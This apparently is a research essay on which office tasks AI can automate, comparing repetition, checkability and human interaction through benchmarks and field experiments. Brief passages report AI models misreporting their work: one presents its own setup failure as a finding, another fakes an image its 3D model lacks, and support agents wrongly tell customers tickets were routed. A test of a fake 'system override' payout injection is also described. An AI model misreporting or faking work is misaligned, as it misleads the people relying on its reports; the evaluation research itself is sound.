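Setup costs used to be a strong reason to automate only frequent tasks. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 to set up process automation and saves $2 per invoice. It has to process 25,000 invoices to break even. At that rate, a task that comes up forty times a year would never be worth automating this way. With a general-purpose AI model, the developer has already paid for the training and spreads the cost over millions of users. An office worker may need only ten minutes to write instructions. If that time costs $10 and the result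 saves $20, the first use recovers the cost. Firms still need volume to justify connecting the model to their own databases or building tests for its output, but for many office tasks volume matters much less than it did.

### An early rubric for machine learning

Economists noticed fairly early that machine learning needed its own criteria. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist, and Tom Mitchell, a computer scientist, listed the features that make a task suitable for it. A year later, they and the economist Daniel Rock applied a rubric based on the list to more than 18,000 O*NET tasks. A task was more suitable if:

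- it had well-defined inputs and outputs
- large sets of digital examples existed or could be created
- it had clear goals and gave clear feedback
- it needed no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense
- nobody needed a detailed explanation of the decision
- some errors were tolerable, with no need for provably correct answers
- what the program had to learn did not change quickly
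- it needed no special dexterity or mobility

Repetition isn't on the list, although repetitive work often provides many examples and changes slowly. Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock found that most occupations included some suitable tasks but that few, if any, consisted entirely of them. They concluded that firms would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit from machine learning.

The rubric suited the systems of its day, which developers typically trained for one purpose, such as labeling photographs or detecting fraud. Some of its criteria are now poor guides to which tasks suit AI. AI models now carry out very long chains of reasoning, and requiring provable correctness can even help them if a program can check the proof. The criterion of clear goals and feedback remains a much better guide.

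### Mathematics as a test of variable work

If variety protected work from automation, AI should be bad at proving theorems that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. Each proof may need a new idea, and there is no earlier solution to copy.

In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. One of Anthropic's Claude models wrote the proof. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways to turn a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with 20 rows and 20 columns, each formula has about 2.4 quintillion terms. A well-known shortcut computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. The theorem means that no comparable shortcut made of additions and multiplications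 exists for the permanent as the grid grows.

Linford (2026), in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*, reports that Anthropic posted the proof in Lean. A computer checks every step of a Lean proof, so a reader only has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the right theorem. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has also helped solve long-open mathematical problems. It scores 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions.

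Proving a theorem is variable, independent and mental work, so variety doesn't protect work in general. A defender of the older rule could reply that only the method varies in mathematics, whereas Jesuthasan and Boudreau's variable work also requires people to adapt the criteria. Their HR consultant, for example, has to work out what each client needs before anyone can say what a good solution would be. Under this narrower rule, work is hard to automate if its criteria are unsettled, regardless of how much the method varies.

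### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested AI models on work its employees regularly do, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Graders applied the same standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

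Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 about 82 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve their work without help.

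In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their answers so tightly that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its setup. In another, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, while a human designer made a simple one. In general, the models did better at clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgment.

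Charts and research plans are recurring tasks at Epoch, whereas people need to prove VP ≠ VNP only once. If frequency were a good guide to what AI can automate first, AI should have managed the charts and research plans before the proof.

The test covers only a few tasks at one organization with demanding standards, and models failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A benchmark that drops tasks once AI can do them tends to make AI look less useful than it is.

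### Long and loosely specified work

Larger tests also suggest that the difficulty lies in loosely specified work, though none isolates it completely. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a task AI can handle. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers time human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. For each AI model, they then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts success half the time, so it measures the difficulty of the tasks the AI can do, not how long the AI can work.

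Even within software, a task's length is only a rough guide to whether a model can complete it. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR warned that its original tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it needed harder ones for newer models.

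METR's tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, with complete instructions and success criteria that a program can check, so its researchers also rated them for "messiness". A review on the blog emptysqua.re describes messiness as 16 factors that make AI perform worse, such as limited resources and irreversible mistakes. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. But a total across 16 factors doesn't show which of them made a task difficult, so tasks that are difficult for different reasons can get the same score, as with the indexes that combine variety with dealing with people.

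Choosing what to aim for seems to be one source of difficulty for AI. In June, METR (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but focused on poorly chosen measures of success in a more open-ended research task. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

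*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) then updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving quickly on work that a program can check, but were weaker on work that needs judgment. When the researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

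Other benchmarks cover more occupations. The table gives results for four of them, which use different scoring methods:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 74% as good as an expert's work or better (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | 30% (February 2026) |
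| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 29 hours | 15.8% as good as a professional's work or better |
| AA-Briefcase | 91 tasks in projects lasting weeks | Not given | 3% fully solved |

GDPval's results have risen fast. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best model matched or beat experts on 47.6 percent of tasks, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that each GDPval task comes with complete instructions and only the files it needs. They expect high scores on such benchmarks to mean that people will delegate more work to AI, not that AI will replace whole professions. Performance on the public tasks may also overstate what models can do. On an extended set of tasks from Mercor, a company that builds AI benchmarks, Fable 5's score drops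 from 78.6 to 65.3 percent and Grok 4.6's from 86.0 to 61.8 percent. The new tasks might be harder, or developers might have tuned the models to tasks like the public ones.

APEX-Agents gives the AI a folder full of irrelevant files and half-finished projects. Its tasks are much shorter than GDPval's, yet the best score on them was much lower. That suggests clutter can matter more than length, but its task writers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, which may also explain the lower score.

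The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as product animations and floor plans. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the highest acceptance rate rose from 2.5 percent to 15.8 percent (about 38 of the 240 projects) in less than a year. AI was no less successful on projects that took people longer. It took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but it still couldn't do some work that professionals do quickly, such as transcribing music.

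AA-Briefcase comes closest to a long office project, with information scattered across thousands of messages, emails and transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best performer, Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 percent of tasks. That score offers office workers limited reassurance, because moderate improvements in quality could turn a model that nearly always needs correction into one that usually doesn't. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 84 percent per criterion, it would complete about 3 percent of tasks. At 97 percent, it would complete 54 percent.

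### Whether checkability predicts better than repetition

Many of these results fit a different attribute, checkability, which is how easily and reliably someone can tell whether a piece of work is good. An invoice entry and a Lean proof are both easy to check, though only the invoice entry is repetitive. It is much harder to tell whether a research plan is the best use of the next six months.

Developers can train AI more easily on tasks whose results can be checked. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Newsroom America attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to this method, which is harder to use when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

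Being able to check answers also helps the people who use AI. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, and its attempts are uncorrelated. With 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99 percent, and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker also accepts 5 percent of wrong answers, it will accept about 5 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, and someone will still have to sort through them. If nobody can check the answers, the user can't tell which of the 500 are correct.

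The Remote Labor Index ran into this problem with an automated judge built to replace people. The judge was adjusted until it matched human verdicts on earlier AI models, then tried on two newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects where human judges accepted 6.3 percent, and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's where they accepted 8.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model didn't contain. To notice this, the judge would have had to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, a skill that AI workers also lack.

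AI also saves less money when its mistakes are expensive to find. The researchers capped Fable 5's costs at $150 per project. If every project reached that cap, each acceptable one would cost about $950, because only 15.8 percent succeed. Clients had paid human freelancers about $600 per project on average, according to Brand and Burnham. Fable 5's actual costs were probably lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to identify the acceptable projects.

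To compare checkability with repetition, it helps to look at tasks where the two come apart:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | Entering invoices | Rejecting loan applications |
| Variable | Proving a theorem | Designing a useful AI evaluation |

Among the variable tasks in the table, checkability could explain a difference that the two older distinctions do not. AI has produced a computer-checked proof of a famous conjecture but no evaluation that METR's staff found useful, even though proving a theorem and designing an evaluation are both variable, independent mental work.

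High volume can make automation worthwhile even when many individual decisions can't be fully checked, as with loan applications. When a bank rejects an applicant, it never learns whether that person would have repaid. Banks have nevertheless used automated credit scores for decades. They can monitor defaults on the loans they grant, and human analysts don't learn what rejected applicants would have done either.

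Some benchmark results are also exceptions to the pattern that AI does better on work that is easy to check. A musician can easily check a transcription against the recording, but AI still couldn't produce one of professional quality in the Remote Labor Index. Conversely, AI does well on GDPval, which has no automatic test of quality and relies on experts to judge reports and presentations. Progress is uneven even within checkable work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

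Some of the AI performance attributed to checkability may have other causes. Mathematics and code are text, which developers have in enormous amounts, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' coding. Many Remote Labor Index projects require images, sound and complicated design software. If AI is better at proving theorems than at making animations, this could be because text is easier for it, whether or not anyone can check the result.

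Research on AI at work can't settle the question yet. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues classify tasks by how much knowledge each one needs, how clear its goal is, how much it depends on other tasks and how much context it requires. A task that scores high on at least three of these counts as complex. More than 70 percent of the experiments they reviewed used simple, well-defined tasks, so there is much less evidence about complex work, where checkability would matter most.

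On current evidence, how easily results can be checked is a better guide than repetition to which variable mental tasks AI will learn to do. Repetition is still useful for judging whether a firm will pay to set up a system around a task. People can make a task more checkable or more repetitive by changing the work to suit the machine, much as they laid tracks for locomotives. For example, mathematicians made proofs easier to check by writing them in Lean, and programmers make software easier to check by writing automatic tests.

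A forecaster using checkability should measure it without asking what AI can do, or the forecast will be circular, like forecasts based on "routine". A bank could give two experienced analysts the same 200 completed loan reviews, note how often they agree on which are good, and compare the time they take to check each one with the time needed to write one. If they often disagree, or if checking takes as long as writing, the bank will save little by having AI write the reviews unless it is willing to use them unchecked.

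## Whether interaction with people protects work from automation

A bank can easily check whether a call-center agent refunded the right amount, so if checkability were all that mattered, AI should learn this work early. Forecasters who consider interactive work safe expect the opposite. They give at least four reasons:

- Machines lack the social skill to comfort people, persuade them or bargain with them.
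- People who work together share context that a machine doesn't have.
- Customers want to deal with a person.
- Someone has to be answerable for what happens.

Better AI could overturn the arguments about social skill and context. It would have less effect on the arguments about customers and responsibility, because those depend on what people want and what the law requires.

### The social intelligence bottleneck

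The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne gave the best-known version of the social skill argument in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They expected three bottlenecks to limit automation: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity and social intelligence. They measured social intelligence with O*NET's ratings of social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others. With other machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could automate each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend these judgments to 702. They estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation.

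Telemarketers were the most exposed occupation, although they spend all day talking to people and trying to persuade them. So even in this model, contact with people wasn't enough to protect an occupation. Frey and Osborne thought computers were weak at the subtler parts of conversation, and noted that chatbots had failed to pass as human even in typed exchanges.

Language models have since become much better at those parts, at least in writing. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare answers from doctors and from ChatGPT to 195 questions that patients had posted on a forum. The raters didn't know who had written each answer. They judged 45 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, against 5 percent of the doctors'. But the doctors were volunteers writing short replies to strangers, and no patients rated the answers. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had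 about 2,200 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they believed in with a language model. Their belief in it fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

### AI job interviewers

An interviewer has to listen and follow up, which is harder than writing one good reply. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that disclosed that it was an AI, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

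Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73 percent received an offer, compared with 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person, although the firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay for at least a month. The revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

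Applicants found the AI significantly less natural to talk to, so its success doesn't seem to have come from charm. But it was more consistent than the human interviewers. Both followed the same guide, but 42 percent of the AI's interviews were comprehensive, against 39 percent of the human ones. Jabarian and Henkel think AI has an advantage when a firm has many workers hold the same conversation, because differences between interviewers then make it harder to see differences between applicants.

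These interviews are therefore a good example of the repetitive interactive work that the economists' categories leave out. They are weak evidence about variable conversations, such as interviewing candidates for finance director. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, also cautions that the experiment covered only one provider, one labor market and one family of jobs.

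### Persuading people and refusing them

AI has done worse at getting people to pay. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human callers who contacted borrowers after a missed loan payment, using a randomized experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cutoff. The AI callers were substantially less effective. Bringing in human callers six days after the missed payment closed much, but not all, of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss other payments.

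Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers may feel less bound by a promise they make to a machine. If so, a lack of social skill is at most part of the problem. A newer voice model might speak far more persuasively than the ones in this study, and borrowers might still feel freer to break the promises they make to it.

Language models also tend to give in. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they concede too much compared with human negotiators. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI customer support agents, which it tested on 668 tickets from simulated customers. No agent paid a $500 credit ordered by a fake "system override" in one customer's message. But when customers who didn't qualify for a payment politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps, roughly nine in ten agents paid.

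A person who gave away money this often would probably lose the job. However, an employer can prevent these payouts without a more socially skilled model. Most of the few agents that refused had a checklist of conditions to go through before any payout. A program can also block the payment until the customer's record shows they qualify, much as a bank can forbid a teller to waive a fee.

### Why people share work

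Deming's 2017 model formalizes the argument about joint work mathematically. In the model, colleagues trade tasks but lose some of the value in coordination, for example when one misunderstands what the other needs. Social skill reduces this loss.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the value of a product idea is the square root of technical work times market research. In a day, an engineer can do 6 units of technical work or 2 of market research, and a marketer can do the reverse. If each works alone and splits the day evenly, each produces √(3 × 1), or 1.73. If each does only what they are best at and swaps half the output, and a share S of what they swap survives the coordination, each ends up with √(3 × 3S). The table compares this pair with two people whose abilities are more even:

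| Units per day at best and worst task | Working alone | Trading, S = 0.8 | Trading, S = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 2 | 1.73 | 2.68 | 2.12 |
| 4 and 3 | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.41 |

The specialists gain from trading even when they coordinate badly. The people with more balanced abilities gain a little if they coordinate well, but otherwise do better alone.

AI could therefore reduce the need for a colleague without having any social skill. Suppose a tool raises the engineer's market research from 2 units a day to 5. The engineer working alone then produces √(3 × 2.5), or 2.74, which is more than the engineer would get from trading with the marketer, even at S = 0.8.

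### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a real case much like this one. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool that used GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts then scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI. The table shows how much better each group did than people who worked alone without it:

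| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | (baseline) | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people | +0.24 | +0.39 |

Working with a colleague improved the work of people without AI, but made almost no difference for people who had it. AI also seems to have supplied some of the expertise that people lacked. Without it, technical staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones, but both proposed more balanced solutions when they used it.

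The experiment covered only the start of a project, and people paired at random for a day had little time to build the shared context that long-standing colleagues have. The AI also improved people's ideas more than their choice among them. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a similar shift in ordinary software work, where developers with AI spent less time on project management and coordination and more on technical work. A lot of interaction between colleagues may therefore disappear even if AI never becomes able to take part in it.

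### AI agents that have to work with a customer

An AI system sometimes needs the other person to do part of the task. If a customer's phone has no signal, for example, a support agent may need the customer to change a setting and report what happens. A family of benchmarks from the company Sierra, beginning with τ-bench ("tau-bench"), tests AI agents in conversations like this with simulated customers. The agent passes if it leaves the business's records in the right state.

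*DuplexWorld* (2026), a newer test of voice agents, notes that in 2025 success rates fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when agents had to guide a user instead of acting alone. That difficulty has nearly disappeared on the original telecom test, where the best score is now 99.1 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*. However, some small models are among the leaders, which may mean that developers have trained for this test.

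On a newer test in banking, the best score was only 51.3 percent at the start of December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*. Earlier in the year, Sierra reported about 63 points of room for improvement, which implies a best score near 37 percent. Agents talk to customers in both tests, but in the banking test they also have to search many disorganized internal documents. The difference in scores between the two tests suggests that agents now find it harder to locate the right policy than to handle the conversation.

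Speech used to be a separate obstacle. In March, *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) reported that a text model could complete 85 percent of 278 customer service tasks, while voice agents completed 31 to 51 percent with clean audio and 26 to 38 percent with background noise and varied accents. By October, the best published voice score was 81.7 percent, for OpenAI's GPT Live 1 with GPT-6 Astra working behind it, according to a table in *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

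*Jarvis* is software that coordinates a fast model, which talks to the caller, and a slower one, which does the work. The two can get out of sync. If a caller says "make it sixty dollars" while several jobs are running, the software has to work out which job the caller means and discard any plan that assumed the old figure. When *Jarvis* replaced another developer's coordination software, with the same two models, the number of tasks completed rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. The comparison was a weak one, because the other software completed none of the hardest tasks, which require changes to a customer's records. Still, the result shows that some failures in conversation come from poor record-keeping rather than a model's inability to understand people.

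AI agents still often fail when customers correct themselves. In Context2Agent Bench, agents resolved 66 percent of tickets from straightforward, cooperative customers, but less than half that share when customers gave a wrong detail and corrected it in their next message. The agents often issued a payment or closed the ticket before the correction arrived. Each ticket had only one type of customer, so some of the difference may come from the tickets.

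All these customers were simulated, and real ones may be harder to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information up front and pushed back less often when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated customers were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a company could overlook problems that affect some of its customers more than others.

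### Questions that AI agents don't ask

The argument about shared context is strongest when nobody has written the context down. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) asked AI developers to build customer service agents for a simulated business and gave them handbooks, emails, transcripts and spreadsheets. In some tasks, only a simulated client knew 20 to 25 of the requirements, and the developers could question the client as they worked.

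Conversation with the client made up 0.3 percent of the developers' actions, and no developer asked more than a handful of questions. One searched three times for a memo that gave a minimum funding amount, decided that the information was missing and delivered the agent anyway. The client would have told it the figure, $2,500, if it had asked. In tasks with a client, agents scored 0.16 on average when their developers asked nothing and 0.50 when their developers asked at least four questions. Better developers may also ask more questions, so asking probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

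Overall, the agents built by the best AI developer passed 23.9 percent of the tests, compared with 82.2 percent for agents that a human expert built with help from a model. This gap overstates the human advantage, because the expert knew the requirements in advance.

The AI support agents in Context2Agent Bench made a similar mistake when the company's documents didn't identify which team owned a certain kind of request. The right response was to leave the field blank or pass the ticket to a person. In six of seven cases, the agents failed all of these tickets. They sent the requests to a team named only in a retired note and told customers they had done so.

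New employees also lack a company's unwritten context, so that lack alone can't explain why an AI system would do worse. A sensible new employee asks colleagues and notices when an answer doesn't settle the question. AI systems can already hold that conversation, but they often fail to recognize that they need one.

### What customers accept

In a December 2023 survey by the research firm Gartner, 64 percent of 5,728 customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. In the interview experiment, however, 78 percent of applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI. Applicants assigned to the AI were about as likely to accept a job offer and recommend the firm as those assigned to a person, and they were less likely to report gender discrimination (3.3 percent against 6.0 percent).

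The two results don't necessarily conflict. A survey question about AI in general may remind people of a chatbot that couldn't help them. The job applicants were choosing between two ways to get an interview, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* gives convenience as a possible reason for their choice. People who prefer a human agent to a bad machine may still choose a machine that is available immediately over a human they would have to wait for.

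A minority do object strongly. Five percent of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, even though a job depended on it. In another recruitment experiment, *Better Together* (2025), only about 25 percent of the applicants invited to an AI interview completed it, but it took 30 to 40 minutes, so many may have been put off by its length rather than by the AI. Someone complaining about a bank charge may be less patient than a job applicant, because they can switch banks.

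The job applicants were not paying for company or comfort. A therapist's client or a diner in an expensive restaurant may value the person as part of the service, so high acceptance of AI recruiters is weak evidence of whether such customers would accept a machine.

### Who has to be answerable

Laws that require human involvement usually apply to the decision or the right to appeal, not to the whole conversation. The European Union's data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows them, people can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. An EU directive that took effect in June 2026 goes further for financial services sold remotely, giving consumers the right to speak to a person if a firm uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain a contract.

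Giving customers a right to deal with a person preserves some interactive work, but perhaps not much. If one customer in fifty asks for a person, the firm can meet its duty with a small team.

A company can also be held responsible for a conversation that none of its employees took part in. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. Rulings like this give companies a reason to test their chatbots carefully, but don't oblige them to employ people to answer questions.

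The recruitment firm kept its recruiters accountable for hiring by leaving the decisions to them. AI took over the interviews, but the recruiters had more to review, and eWeek reports that they spent about twice as long on notes from AI interviews as on notes from human ones. In this case, accountability kept people employed, but on reviewing, which is a more independent task than interviewing.

### Customer support

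All four arguments apply to customer support, where companies have tried AI on a large scale. At first, they mostly used it to help agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents at a company that was introducing an AI assistant. The company introduced it in stages, which let the researchers compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided what to send.

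Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems. A single agent seldom meets these problems and would find them variable, but the company's pooled records contain enough cases for the system to learn from.

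The assistant also affected how customers and agents interacted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customers became more polite and asked for a manager less often. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that agents with an assistant replied faster and sent a larger share of the messages, while customers contributed less. The agents still took more of a lead later in the chat, when the assistant was no longer active.

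If the number of issues stays the same, a 15 percent gain lets the company use about 13 percent fewer agent hours (1 − 1/1.15). Replacing agents can save many more hours, and some companies have tried it. In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began to recruit people again so that customers could always reach one. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot, then reversed the cuts and apologized after finding that it still needed the staff. Salesforce, however, said that AI had helped it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000.

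Companies choose which figures to publish, and the share of conversations AI handles can be misleading. Suppose a call center gets 600 simple calls a day that take 5 minutes each and 400 difficult ones that take 15. If AI takes over every simple call, it handles 60 percent of the calls but saves only a third of the time (3,000 of 9,000 minutes). The remaining agents also lose the easy calls that gave them a rest between the hard ones.

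Studies of employment across many occupations, not just support, have found effects of very different sizes. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1 percent. For customer service representatives, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2024 that employment would fall by 5 percent over ten years. That forecast came before the voice agents of 2026, which complete far more of the test calls, so it now seems to understate the decline.

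### Which kinds of interaction still slow automation

Contact with people no longer does much by itself to protect a task from automation. AI can conduct thousands of job interviews and complete most standard support calls in tests, so a forecaster who marks a task as safe because it involves talking to people will often be wrong. Social skill protects work less than Frey and Osborne expected, at least where success means asking good questions or writing a sympathetic reply. Social skill still matters when someone has to refuse a persistent customer or get a promise that the other person will keep, although software checks can handle many refusals.

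Interdependence slows automation more, especially when the other person knows something that nobody has recorded, or changes their mind halfway through. When a teller and the fraud department work out how to release a frozen account, each may need to ask the other questions that no procedure lists. But this protection may not last long, because scores on conversational tests have risen quickly. It also fails if AI gives one worker enough of a colleague's expertise that the two no longer need to talk.

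The need for a human presence has the least evidence behind it, but it could outlast the others. It protects work only where customers would pay or wait for a person, or where the law lets them insist on one. Most people resetting a password probably wouldn't wait ten minutes for a person, but a widow closing her husband's account might, even if voice models improved.

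## Labelling tasks and testing the labels against measures of AI exposure

To test whether the two attributes predict much across a whole economy, researchers label large numbers of tasks and compare the labels with a separate measure of what AI could do. A few hand-picked comparisons, such as invoices with theorems or password resets with merger talks, help explain the attributes but are not enough for this test. The results can depend heavily on how researchers label the tasks and make the comparison.

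### Rubrics, raters and agreement

Researchers start by writing a rubric, which defines each label and usually gives examples. Raters, who may be people or language models, then apply it to every task. At least two raters label some of the same tasks so the researchers can check how often the raters agree.

The rubric has to define each attribute precisely. A cashier's work is interactive if "interactive" means only having contact with other people, but not if it means that two people must work out a result together.

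Raw agreement is easy to overrate, because raters will agree on some tasks by luck. Suppose two raters each label 70 of 100 tasks repetitive and 30 variable. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would both say "repetitive" 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both say "variable" 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would agree on 58 percent of the tasks. Suppose they actually agree on 80 percent. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

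kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate". If each rater had labelled 90 percent of the tasks repetitive, chance alone would give 82 percent agreement, so the same 80 percent would be worse than chance, with a kappa of −0.11.

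A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, since two raters can share a misunderstanding. This is a particular worry when both raters are language models that learned from much of the same text.

Poor labels can hide a real pattern. Suppose AI could do 60 percent of repetitive tasks and 30 percent of variable ones, and the two kinds are equally common. If a rater mislabels one task in five at random, a fifth of the tasks labelled repetitive will really be variable, and AI could do 54 percent of that group. For the tasks labelled variable, the figure would be 36 percent, so the gap would appear to be 18 points instead of 30. Mistakes that aren't random can widen a gap or create a false one, as when a rater calls a task repetitive because a machine could obviously do it.

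### An accountant's week

Raters could agree perfectly and still give a misleading picture if the list of tasks is too coarse. Take an invented accountant who works 40 hours a week:

| Task | Hours | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping ledgers | 12 | Repetitive, independent |
| Preparing annual accounts | 10 | Repetitive, independent |
| Answering routine client queries | 6 | Repetitive, interactive |
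| Advising on restructuring | 8 | Variable, interactive |
| Reviewing juniors' work | 4 | Variable, interactive |

Repetitive independent work takes up 22 hours, or 55 percent, of the accountant's week. A forecaster who expects machines to take over this work first would conclude that more than half of the accountant's time is at risk.

But preparing accounts includes several kinds of work. Suppose the accountant spends 5 of the 10 hours gathering figures, 3 judging doubtful items, such as whether a customer will ever pay an old debt, and 2 discussing the accounts with the client. Gathering figures is still repetitive and independent. Judging doubtful items is variable and independent, and the discussion is variable and interactive. The shares of the week then change:

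| | Accounts as one task | Accounts as three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive, independent | 55% | 42.5% |
| Repetitive, interactive | 15% | 15% |
| Variable, independent | 0% | 7.5% |
| Variable, interactive | 30% | 35% |

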